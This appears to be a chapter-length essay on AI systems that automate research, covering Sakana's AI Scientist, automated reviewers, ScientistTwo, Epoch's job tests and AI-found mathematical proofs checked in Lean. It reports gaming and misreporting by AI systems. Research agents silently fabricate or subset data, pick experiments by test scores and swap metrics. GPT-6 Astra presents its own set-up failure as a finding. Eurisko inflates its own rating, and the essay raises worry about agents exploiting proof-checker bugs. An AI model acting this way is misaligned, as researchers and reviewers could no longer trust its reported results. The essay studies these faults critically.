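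## The AI Scientist: automating research on machine learning

Autonomous laboratories still need people to repair the robots, but research on machine learning largely avoids this problem because its experiments run on computers. A researcher changes how a program learns from data, trains it, and measures how well it does on examples it has not seen. In August 2024, *The AI Scientist* introduced a system from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, that automates this process. The system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, writes a paper about them and then reviews the paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (*Nature*, 2026), including what happened when they submitted the system's papers to human reviewers.

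### Working from a template

In template mode, a person supplies code that runs a small standard experiment, such as training a language model on the works of Shakespeare. A language model then proposes variations on that experiment and on its own earlier proposals, much as the models in AlphaEvolve propose changes to programs. For each idea, the model writes a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and scores from 1 to 10 how interesting, novel and feasible the idea is.

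To check whether an idea is new, the system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that closely resemble published work. This automates Swanson's test of whether anyone has already published the link, although a search can miss an idea published under a different name.

The system plans up to five experiments for each idea it pursues, and a coding assistant called Aider changes the template to run them. If the code crashes, Aider receives the error message and can try again up to four times. After each experiment, the model writes notes that it uses to plan the next. It then fills in a blank conference paper section by section from the notes and plots, and searches for related work to cite.

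### Searching without a template

Template mode limits the research to what can be developed from one piece of human-written code. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) also reports that the first version's experiments were often short-sighted. In the newer, open-ended mode, the system writes its own starting code and organises its experiments as a tree.

Each node of the tree is a script together with its results and plots. The system picks several nodes at a time and creates a child from each, trying to repair the parent if its code crashed or its plots were unclear, and to improve on it otherwise. A language model judges which working nodes are most promising. The search passes through four stages: a basic prototype, the tuning of settings, the main experiments, and *ablations*, which remove or change one component at a time to see whether it matters. At the end of each stage, a model picks the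 best node as the starting point for the next.

One run investigated shortcuts. If most of the 3s in a set of training images are red, a program may learn to recognise red things instead of the shape of a 3. Since shortcuts tend to be easy to learn, the system proposed a penalty that slows the learning of whatever a network picks up fastest. It began by building a set of handwritten digits with misleading colours. At later nodes it fixed a crash, tuned the strength of the penalty and added photographs of faces and birds. Its ablations varied details such as how long to wait before applying the penalty. A full run takes from several hours to more than 15.

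Lu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 for ideas and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for code, both models from 2025. The system could load public data sets by itself, and people could add others.

### The automated reviewer

Lu's team could not read hundreds of papers to find out which version of the system worked best, so they built an Automated Reviewer. A language model reads the finished paper and writes five independent reviews, following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The model then acts as the senior reviewer, weighing the five reviews and deciding whether to accept the paper.

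The team tested it on papers that people had submitted to another leading conference, ICLR, which publishes all its decisions. For comparison, they used a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer would also accept and the share of rejected papers that it would also reject. Random guessing gives about 50 per cent.

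| | Balanced accuracy | Would accept a rejected paper | Would reject an accepted paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer (ICLR 2025) | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The 2025 papers appeared after the model's training data ended, so that data could not have included the decisions on them. On older papers, some of which may have been in the training data, the model's balanced accuracy was 69 per cent.

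Lu and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people. Its balanced accuracy is similar, though, as they note, the two conferences had different papers. But the Automated Reviewer errs towards leniency, whereas human reviewers err towards strictness. The main ICLR conference in 2025 accepted 32 per cent of submissions. Out of 100 such submissions, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 27 of the 32 that the conference accepted and 35 of the 68 that it rejected, so more than half of its acceptances would be papers that the conference had turned down. A second human committee would accept about 15 of the 32 and 12 of the 68. Leniency is the worse fault in a reviewer whose job is to filter the output of a machine that can write papers continuously.

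Sakana's team mainly used the reviewer to compare versions of The AI Scientist. Papers scored higher when newer language models wrote them and when the system had more computing time. Papers from the best versions came close, on average, to the borderline for acceptance at a conference workshop.

### Three papers at a workshop

To see how human reviewers would judge the system's papers, the team submitted three to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of machine learning and ideas that failed to work. Workshops are smaller events attached to a conference and accept papers more readily; this one accepted 70 per cent. The organisers and a university ethics board approved the test. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones.

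The system received only the workshop's broad theme. It produced the ideas, code and text without human edits, but people chose the most promising outputs at each stage. They selected the final three by checking whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was correct.

One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. This put it in the top 45 per cent of submissions and above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The other two did not meet the threshold. The team withdrew all three, as they had promised, because the field has no agreed rules for publishing AI-generated papers.

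The result shows that the system could produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not that it could do so reliably. At a workshop that accepts 70 per cent of submissions, three ordinary papers would on average yield two acceptances, and would yield one or none only about one time in five. Lu and colleagues correctly say that the human filtering saved money and didn't affect the papers, since the system would have produced the same three among others. But people had already screened those three for working code, so the success rate for everything the system wrote was presumably lower than one in three. The researchers' own review found that one of the three deserved a place at a workshop and none at the main conference.

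They list other common faults, including naive ideas, code that did not implement the main idea, errors in the experiments, duplicate figures and inaccurate citations. Readers can find an invented reference by looking it up, but code that tests something other than what the paper describes is much harder to find, because readers of the paper never see it.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) notes that in 2025 the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted an AI-assisted paper from a system called Zochi. Zochi's makers require human experts to check its work after the idea stage, after the experiments and after the writing.

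### Faults that do not appear in the paper

Luo and colleagues tested whether The AI Scientist-v2 and another open system, Agent Laboratory, follow ordinary scientific practice when nobody is watching each step. They invented a puzzle for the systems to study, so that it could not have been in any model's training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The researchers looked for four kinds of misconduct or carelessness.

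Each system had to choose four of 20 data sets, which ranged from easy to very hard. The data sets had meaningless names, but each was listed with the best previous score. The systems tended to choose data sets with high previous scores, which were the easy ones, or the first few in the list. They did not favour the data sets on which their own methods did well, so this looks more like carelessness than an attempt to inflate the results.

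The researchers deliberately corrupted some of the labels to check whether the systems trained on the test data. If 20 per cent of the labels are flipped, for example, a legitimate method cannot score above about 80 per cent on the test, so a higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test data. Neither system did this, but both sometimes made up their own data or used only part of the data provided, and left this out of the paper.

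The study found no sign that either system reported only flattering measures of success. But the order in which the instructions listed the measures could affect the systems' choice, and the systems sometimes replaced the measure the user had asked for.

**Selective reporting.** Both systems choose which experiments to write up using a score that includes results on the test data, and they favoured experiments with good test results even when the training results were poor. This is the most serious of the four. Suppose a system tries ten variants of a method, each with a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and tests each on 1,000 examples. By luck alone, the best of the ten will score about 72 per cent on average. If the system reports only that variant, it will claim an improvement that doesn't exist.

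The researchers then had a language model look for these faults. It was right 51 per cent of the time, about chance, when it could read only the finished paper, and 74 per cent when it could also read the system's logs and code. The researchers recommend that conferences require both the logs and the code.

These results come from 2025 systems. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. This applies well to crashes and clumsy code, which better models fix, but less well to choosing experiments by their test scores. That fault was in the pipeline's design, so a more capable model in the same pipeline would still receive the scores.

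### Sakana's Agentic Scientist

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), presented in October, describes Sakana's next version, which changes the design in several such places. Before any research starts, the system writes two scoring programs, one to guide the search and one to measure the final result, and checks that they are independent and use different data. If both programs work as intended, picking the luckiest variant in the search no longer inflates the final score.

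The system also uses separate agents to propose ideas and to test them. In each cycle, one agent reads the earlier results and writes a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, along with a plan and a list of criteria, but is not allowed to run anything. A second agent writes and runs the code and has to show that the criteria are met. Several pairs work in parallel and share their conclusions. The system then runs ablations on the best program and writes the paper, linking each number in the text to the file it came from. Another agent looks for claims that go beyond the data.

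Lange and colleagues do not think that stronger models alone would be enough. They argue that fully autonomous agents have a narrow "ideation radius". The agents' ideas stay close to the starting point and they pursue whatever raises the score next, so they adjust settings more than they do research. Lange and colleagues propose better orchestration, the software that divides up the work, passes on results and checks each step. They report that removing parts of it made the research less reliable. Sakana built the orchestration, so the claim would be stronger from a group with no system of its own, but it agrees with what Luo's team found about pipeline design.

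The evidence for the system's results is mixed. Without human help, it developed an optimisation method that matched or beat the well-established CMA-ES on five of seven control tasks not used in training. The method is now available in an open software library, although the library is Lange's own. A development version of the system also helped to write a paper on training neural networks without backpropagation, the usual learning algorithm, and the ALIFE 2026 conference on artificial life accepted it for a talk. People checked that paper and made limited edits, so its acceptance is evidence about researchers working with the system rather than the system alone. The 2025 workshop paper is still the only one that Sakana's systems produced without such help and human reviewers approved.

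### ScientistTwo and its 86 wins

Google researchers made a larger claim in September 2026. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected 107 research problems from papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences. The system had to beat the published method on each problem, and did so on 86 (80.4 per cent), with an average relative improvement of 25.2 per cent.

ScientistTwo starts by listing the weaknesses of the published method, then generates ideas to fix them and ranks the ideas by novelty. It reproduces the published result on a small part of the data and tries its best ideas there first. Ideas that do well go on to the full set of tests, where they must beat the published results. The system adjusts ideas that nearly work, and another agent combines lessons from successes and failures into new ideas. Once an idea beats the published results, the system runs ablations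 and drafts a paper. A simulated reviewer criticises the draft, another agent runs extra experiments to answer the criticism, and the cycle repeats until the reviewer's score is good enough.

The 86 wins come from comparing agents with human researchers on the same problems, so they are much more informative than a score for writing. But they were easier to achieve than they sound, because the agents began with the finished human paper, including its rules for which data sets and measures to use, and the human authors had no chance to reply. The system could also try many ideas against the full tests before declaring a winner, so some of the smaller wins may be partly luck of the kind that Luo's team warned about.

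The average improvement is hard to interpret, because relative figures depend on whether one measures accuracy or errors. Raising accuracy from 90 to 92 per cent is a relative improvement of 2.2 per cent, but the same change cuts errors from 10 to 8 per cent, a relative improvement of 20 per cent. With problems as varied as robotics, privacy and game theory, a few large percentages can also pull up the average.

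### What a high score from an automated reviewer shows

ScientistTwo's papers also scored higher, on average, than accepted human papers from ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025 when judged by the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system. A second automated reviewer, ScholarPeer, also scored them. The two reviewers differed widely on one paper that Nam and colleagues present as a case study, which ScholarPeer scored 8.0 out of 10 and the Stanford system 6.5.

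A score of this kind is evidence that a manuscript resembles those that conferences accept. It is probably clear, compares its method with the right earlier ones and includes the usual ablations. A program must be able to do these things to be useful as a researcher. But the score does not show that the results are correct, since the 51 per cent in Luo's audit suggests that readers can learn almost nothing from a paper alone about how its authors chose the experiments.

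Scores also lose value when a system works to raise them. ScientistTwo revises its drafts until a simulated reviewer is satisfied, so its papers are already tuned to that type of reviewer. Even if a different system gives the final score, two language models may have similar preferences. *The Little Scientist* (2026) makes this objection to Sakana's early systems, in which an AI reviewer decided whether a paper was good enough while sharing the biases of the model that wrote it. Loopholes in a language model's judgment are much harder to find than those AlphaEvolve's candidates exploited in scoring programs, which people could at least inspect and repair.

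Human reviewers, like automated ones, see little more than the paper, and two human committees agree with each other only slightly more than chance would suggest. But ordinary peer review was never meant to be the only check. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that every system of publication assumes that the author has already checked the work and answers for it. When one agent writes the paper and another reviews it, nobody has done that first check.

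They ran into this themselves when they gave groups of coding agents a short description of a topic in optimisation theory or physical science and told them to make progress and not stop. Within weeks the agents had written so many notes, drafts and proofs that the two researchers expected to need months to review it all. They found no major error in the part they had checked. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46 per cent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Demand for automated reviewers will therefore grow whether or not they are good at finding mistakes.

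### Agents against Epoch AI's own staff standard

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. Each task had a list of requirements, and a score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

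Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They warn against reading this as 65 per cent of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

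In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up first, but an automated reviewer that read only the resulting paper would probably have taken the failures for an interesting result.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the employee standard. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hong and colleagues had suggested in October that benchmarks can make models look better than they are because they are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models specifically to do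 well on them.

Grading by hand against a real employer's standard avoids most of the problems with automated scores, but the standard is strict. People's first drafts also come back for revision, and a model that meets 65 per cent of the requirements may still save a colleague some time, although somebody has to find and fix each mistake. The selection of tasks also makes it more likely that models will fail all of them, because tasks that models master are removed from the test. Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and it has since partly automated that job.

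The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from two projects in which agents did everything from the literature review to the final paper. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved almost every technical problem themselves, and people stepped in mainly for practical matters such as passwords. People the researchers had surveyed underestimated the agents' engineering ability. Human experts criticised other aspects of the work. One could not see why the quantity the agents had studied mattered, and another objected to a general conclusion drawn from a few experiments. The agents' own final review raised a similar doubt about that conclusion, so they could recognise the weakness, at least once the work was done.

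*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a newer study published on 30 November 2026, measures how much agents help people. Two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked every participant to make a program for training a language model run faster. They randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an older Claude model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot, and no agent worked alone, so it doesn't show how either model compares with an unaided researcher. The task also had a single number to improve, which suits agents well, and it didn't include deciding whether the program was worth speeding up.

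### The six questions

People chose the field or theme for The AI Scientist, and ScientistTwo's problems came from published papers, but both systems chose their own specific ideas. Both represented problems as computer code, with data sets and measures of success that machine-learning researchers already used. In template mode, people also wrote the starting code. Language models generated the ideas, and computer experiments tested them. Automated reviewers judged most of the papers, but human reviewers judged the three that Sakana submitted to a workshop, after people had checked the papers' code. The AI Scientist scored how interesting its own ideas were, but human researchers decided whether the finished work was worth publishing.

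## Open mathematical problems solved by AI

A complete mathematical proof contains everything needed to check it, whereas reviewers of an AI-written machine learning paper have to trust that the code did what the text describes. Computers had proved theorems since the Logic Theorist of the 1950s, but people chose the theorems. In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, finished AM, a program meant to decide for itself which ideas were worth exploring.

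### AM, Eurisko and Graffiti

The program AM started with about 115 basic concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and about 240 heuristics for creating new concepts and rating how interesting they were. It kept a list of possible tasks and always took the one with the highest score. One heuristic was to look at cases where an interesting operation gives an extreme result. AM applied this to the operation that lists a number's divisors. Looking for numbers with very few divisors, it reached those with exactly two, which are the primes. It then conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM had no means of proving anything, and mathematicians already knew both statements, the second as Goldbach's conjecture.

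Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984) that Lenat's account of AM was misleading, and that some heuristics were so specialised that they seemed to exist for the sake of one discovery. Lenat and John Seely Brown defended the program the same year in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, but gave its notation much of the credit. AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by changing those programs slightly. One of these programs treats two lists as equal if their first items are equal and the rest of each list is equal. Without the condition on the first items, it only checks whether the two lists run out at the same moment. It then tests whether they have the same length, which is the beginning of the idea of number.

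Lisp is built from lists and functions that call themselves, and elementary mathematics can be built from much the same parts, so a small change to a Lisp program often produced a meaningful mathematical concept. As AM moved further into number theory, useful changes became rare and AM found little more. Eight years before Chalmers, French and Hofstadter made their objection, Lenat and Brown accepted that much of a program's success at discovery can come from a good representation.

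Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also change its own heuristics. One heuristic earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of successful concepts. AlphaEvolve's candidates later exploited similar loopholes in their scoring. King says AM and Eurisko addressed the still unresolved challenge of how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify.

Graffiti, a program that Siemion Fajtlowicz developed at the University of Houston from the mid-1980s, produced conjectures for people to prove. It worked on graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The program calculated many quantities for each graph in a stored collection and proposed inequalities that held for all of them. To limit trivial conjectures, it kept a new one only if it was sharper than every earlier one for at least one graph. One conjecture was that the average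 distance between points in a connected graph is at most the size of the largest group of points with no line between any two. For three points in a row, the average distance is 4/3 and the largest such group has two points. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988, and other mathematicians proved or refuted many more from the list that Fajtlowicz circulated.

### How Lean checks a proof

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The one behind most of the results of 2026 is Lean. Here is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

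```
theorem even_add (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines state the theorem that if a is twice some whole number m, and b is twice some whole number n, then a + b is twice m + n. The last line is the proof, which replaces a with 2 × m and b with 2 × n, and multiplies out the right-hand side using a rule from Lean's library. Both sides then become 2 × m + 2 × n, so Lean accepts. Without the step for b, the two sides would not match, and Lean would reject the proof.

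If someone mistakenly types `b = 2 * m` and changes the conclusion to `2 * (m + m)`, Lean will still accept the proof. The file will look almost the same, but the theorem will cover only the sum of an even number with itself. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement, but a person still has to check that the statement is what mathematicians meant.

Lean checks long proofs for errors so that mathematicians do not have to. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof about the densest way to stack spheres. Referees spent four years on it and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then organised a formal proof, which a computer can check, and his team completed it in 2014. Language models now translate such proofs into formal ones in hours.

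The checker could itself contain a mistake. Lean checks every proof with a small trusted component, the kernel, and its developers recommend also running independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share the same bug (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). In 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs in kernels, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being explicitly asked, but he still wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

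### The results of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the central conjecture about a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 (OpenAI, 2026). Erdős asked how many pairs among n dots on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and the conjecture concerned how fast that number can grow as n increases. Four dots at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while four dots forming two equilateral triangles with a shared side give five. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that experts had mostly tried to prove the conjecture, and that even someone who doubted it would probably not have followed such a tedious route without some hint of success. Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians OpenAI asked to check the proof, soon improved on the model's arrangement of dots.

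In August OpenAI solved ten more problems, including whether "non-sofic" groups exist, a central question in group theory. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. People wrote the manuscripts with help from the same model, which then formalised each argument in Lean.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with some tiny part of the fluid moving infinitely fast after a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on this. After 88 hours and almost five million messages to each other, the agents had a proof that a smooth flow can break down in this way. Another model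 then formalised the proof in 17 hours. The result cost several million dollars.

The agents built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already produced such breakdowns by adding up an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows, which they call layers. The external force pushing the fluid was smooth for each layer but not for the sum, and the prize problem requires a smooth force. Similarly, every term of sin x + (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 + … is smooth, but the total has sudden jumps. The agents found layers whose combined force stays smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

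The announcement also started a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using several companies' models on closely related problems. OpenAI admitted that rumours of their progress prompted its own attempt, and Buckmaster's statement appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to the pair's work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries, a question that also worried Mestre in Copenhagen. OpenAI conceded priority on the equations for fluids without friction and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, will not claim the prize.

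On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 solved problems out of about 4,000 that the company gave its model. OpenAI described 63 per cent as full solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions of special cases. Only 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics, but the withdrawals show why Lean is useful, since a subtly wrong proof can look right until it is checked.

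A language model also found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere. Mathematicians had tried since 1947 either to find one or to prove that none exists, Quanta Magazine reports. Such a structure divides the sphere into pieces and labels the points of each piece with complex numbers, so that the labels change in a well-behaved way from one piece to the next. Mathematicians have known since the 1850s that one complex number per point is enough on the surface of an ordinary ball, but in six dimensions each point needs three. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

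*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when at most four were resolved in any one year. AI produced some of the 2026 solutions alone, and people produced others with heavy AI assistance, so the count measures the combined progress of mathematicians and AI rather than what AI can do unaided.

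The analysis also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single objects that refute a general claim. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. The share was similar in OpenAI's October release, with 78 counterexamples among 372 results. Famous cases such as the unit-distance problem may have made counterexamples seem more typical of AI results than they are.

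### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates about 78,628. The estimate is 130 too high. The hypothesis, if true, limits such errors. For any x above about 2,657, the error is less than

√x × ln x / (8π),

which is about 550 for x = 1,000,000. Riemann connected the primes to a function called zeta, and in particular to its zeros, the inputs at which it equals 0. Each relevant zero is a complex number, and one whose real part is β contributes an error that grows roughly like x to the power β. The hypothesis states that β is ½ for all of them, which gives the square root in the formula.

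Two other AI results on the zeros came first. In August Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude, after an unsuccessful attempt on the full hypothesis, had raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which says that every β is below some fixed number smaller than 1. Until then nobody could rule out zeros with β arbitrarily close to 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University as saying that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this one.

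On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, and of its generalisation to a family of related functions that govern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes months of repeated work in which Alpöge, an expert in number theory, guided Claude. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

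Alpöge's phrase implies that he contributed more earlier on. Epoch AI, which keeps a benchmark of open problems, counts one as "solved by AI" only if the core ideas are unambiguously the AI's, and has not counted problems where the human authors said they could not clearly separate their ideas from the AI's. The Riemann proof might not pass that test, although no mathematician had managed it without Claude.

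Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library of 17 million lines. He explained that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No referee could read that, so everything depended on the machine check. Eight days earlier the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any such proof, and in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers answered all four within a day:

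- **Is the formal statement right?** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in number theory had vetted it.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- **Does it prove that statement and not a similar one?** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical.
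- **Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?** Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it, including two that come with proofs of their own reliability. They ran on a plain export of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not affect.

The third check guards against errors like the one in the even-number example. This check was fairly easy here because people had stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean before anyone had a proof. For a less famous problem, the same model might write both the statement and the proof, and an expert would then have to read the statement closely.

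Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas behind them.

Understanding the proof has been slower. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard said, four days after the release. By 22 November Rubinstein had produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to 13 statements in the language of ordinary number theory and leaves their proofs to the Lean code. The guide therefore shows the outline of the argument and where the difficult parts are.

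On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, down from 17 million. Rubinstein's team confirmed it the next day with six kernels. There is also a "readable" edition of 300,000 lines. Most of the original was therefore unnecessary, and a person could at least begin to read the shorter proof.

Number theorists had made faster progress with the quasi-Riemann proof, and within two weeks they had worked out that it contained no new concepts. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of the techniques came from Dunn and Radziwiłł.

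Terence Tao had argued in the summer that mathematicians should give less credit for proving a result first and more for explaining it and finding its right proof. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, saying that an argument that gives people no understanding is not a proof. Their objection is as much about the word "proof" as about mathematics, since they can make it without doubting that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

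### A physics challenge: nine loops

A physics result from September is a cleaner test of what a model can do alone, because an outsider chose the problem in advance. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, was tired of conflicting expert opinions about AI. In August he challenged AI companies on his blog to solve a long-standing problem in his old subfield, using only as much computing as an ordinary academic could afford. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) explains that he wanted a calculation because nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it.

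One problem involved a *scattering amplitude*, a quantity physicists use to predict what happens when particles collide. They calculate it as a series of corrections called loops. Each further loop makes the work exponentially harder, and most calculations stop at two or three. In a simplified theory that physicists use for testing methods, a team led by Lance Dixon of Stanford had calculated the six-particle amplitude to three loops in 2011 and to eight loops in 2023.

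Dixon's method, the bootstrap, starts with every function of the expected type and uses physical laws to eliminate candidates until one is left, which avoids calculating the corrections directly. In a toy version, the candidates have the form a + bx + cx², with three unknown numbers. If the answer must not change when x is replaced by 1 − x, then b = −c. If it must also be 0 at x = 0, then a = 0, and if it must be 1 at x = ½, only 4x(1 − x) is left. The actual answer at nine loops has more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients.

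张 (2026), in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, reports that two physicists at Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available model, a one-sentence description of the problem and then asked only for progress reports every few hours. Over several days, Claude did the whole calculation by two separate routes, each costing one to two thousand dollars, and all the coefficients agreed. This agreement is good evidence that the result is correct, but both routes depended on the same model's understanding of the problem, so Dixon's independent verification matters.

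According to 4 gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026), von Hippel meant the title of his challenge, "It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field", as a joke but was more serious about the content. Claude met the challenge within weeks. It used Dixon's method, so the result is evidence of long, accurate, unsupervised work rather than of a new idea. In November, Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) reported further results on questions from the search for a theory of quantum gravity.

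### Problems and theories from machines

People, rather than models, posed the problems behind all the 2026 results above. Riemann, Erdős, the Clay institute and von Hippel supplied them, and OpenAI's model worked through a list of 4,000. Counting solved problems by how often papers mention them, as djbinder did, cannot reveal machine-generated questions, because the count includes only problems that people already discuss. Graffiti remains the clearer precedent for such questions, since mathematicians worked on its conjectures for years, although Fajtlowicz had chosen the quantities it compared.

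Getting AI to explain why a result matters is harder than getting a proof from it. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes letting Claude look for problems that suited it. Claude noticed that calculations from his field also appear in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Schwartz reports that many of these connections were correct but unremarkable until specialists in those fields steered the work towards questions they cared about.

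Mathematicians disagree about what matters. Thomas Bloom, who helped choose Epoch's open problems, writes in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that tastes differ widely, even on its editorial board. After the October release, a group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, compares the complaint to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who wanted his identities. The complaint is odd because mathematicians had posed the problems.

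AI systems have come closer to contributing ideas that others build on. Sawin improved the AI-generated unit-distance construction, as Tao and his colleagues had improved one of AlphaEvolve's. The ideas these systems use often come from people. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. Mathematicians also do much of their work by applying old tools in unexpected places.

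Unlike a solution, a theory supplies new concepts that other people adopt because they make many problems easier. Nobody had reported a theory from a machine by early December 2026, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the proofs most likely to contain new concepts are weeks old and few people can yet read them. If the 76,000 lines on the Riemann hypothesis turn out to contain a concept that number theorists start to use, Claude will have done what Lenat hoped AM would do.

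### The six questions

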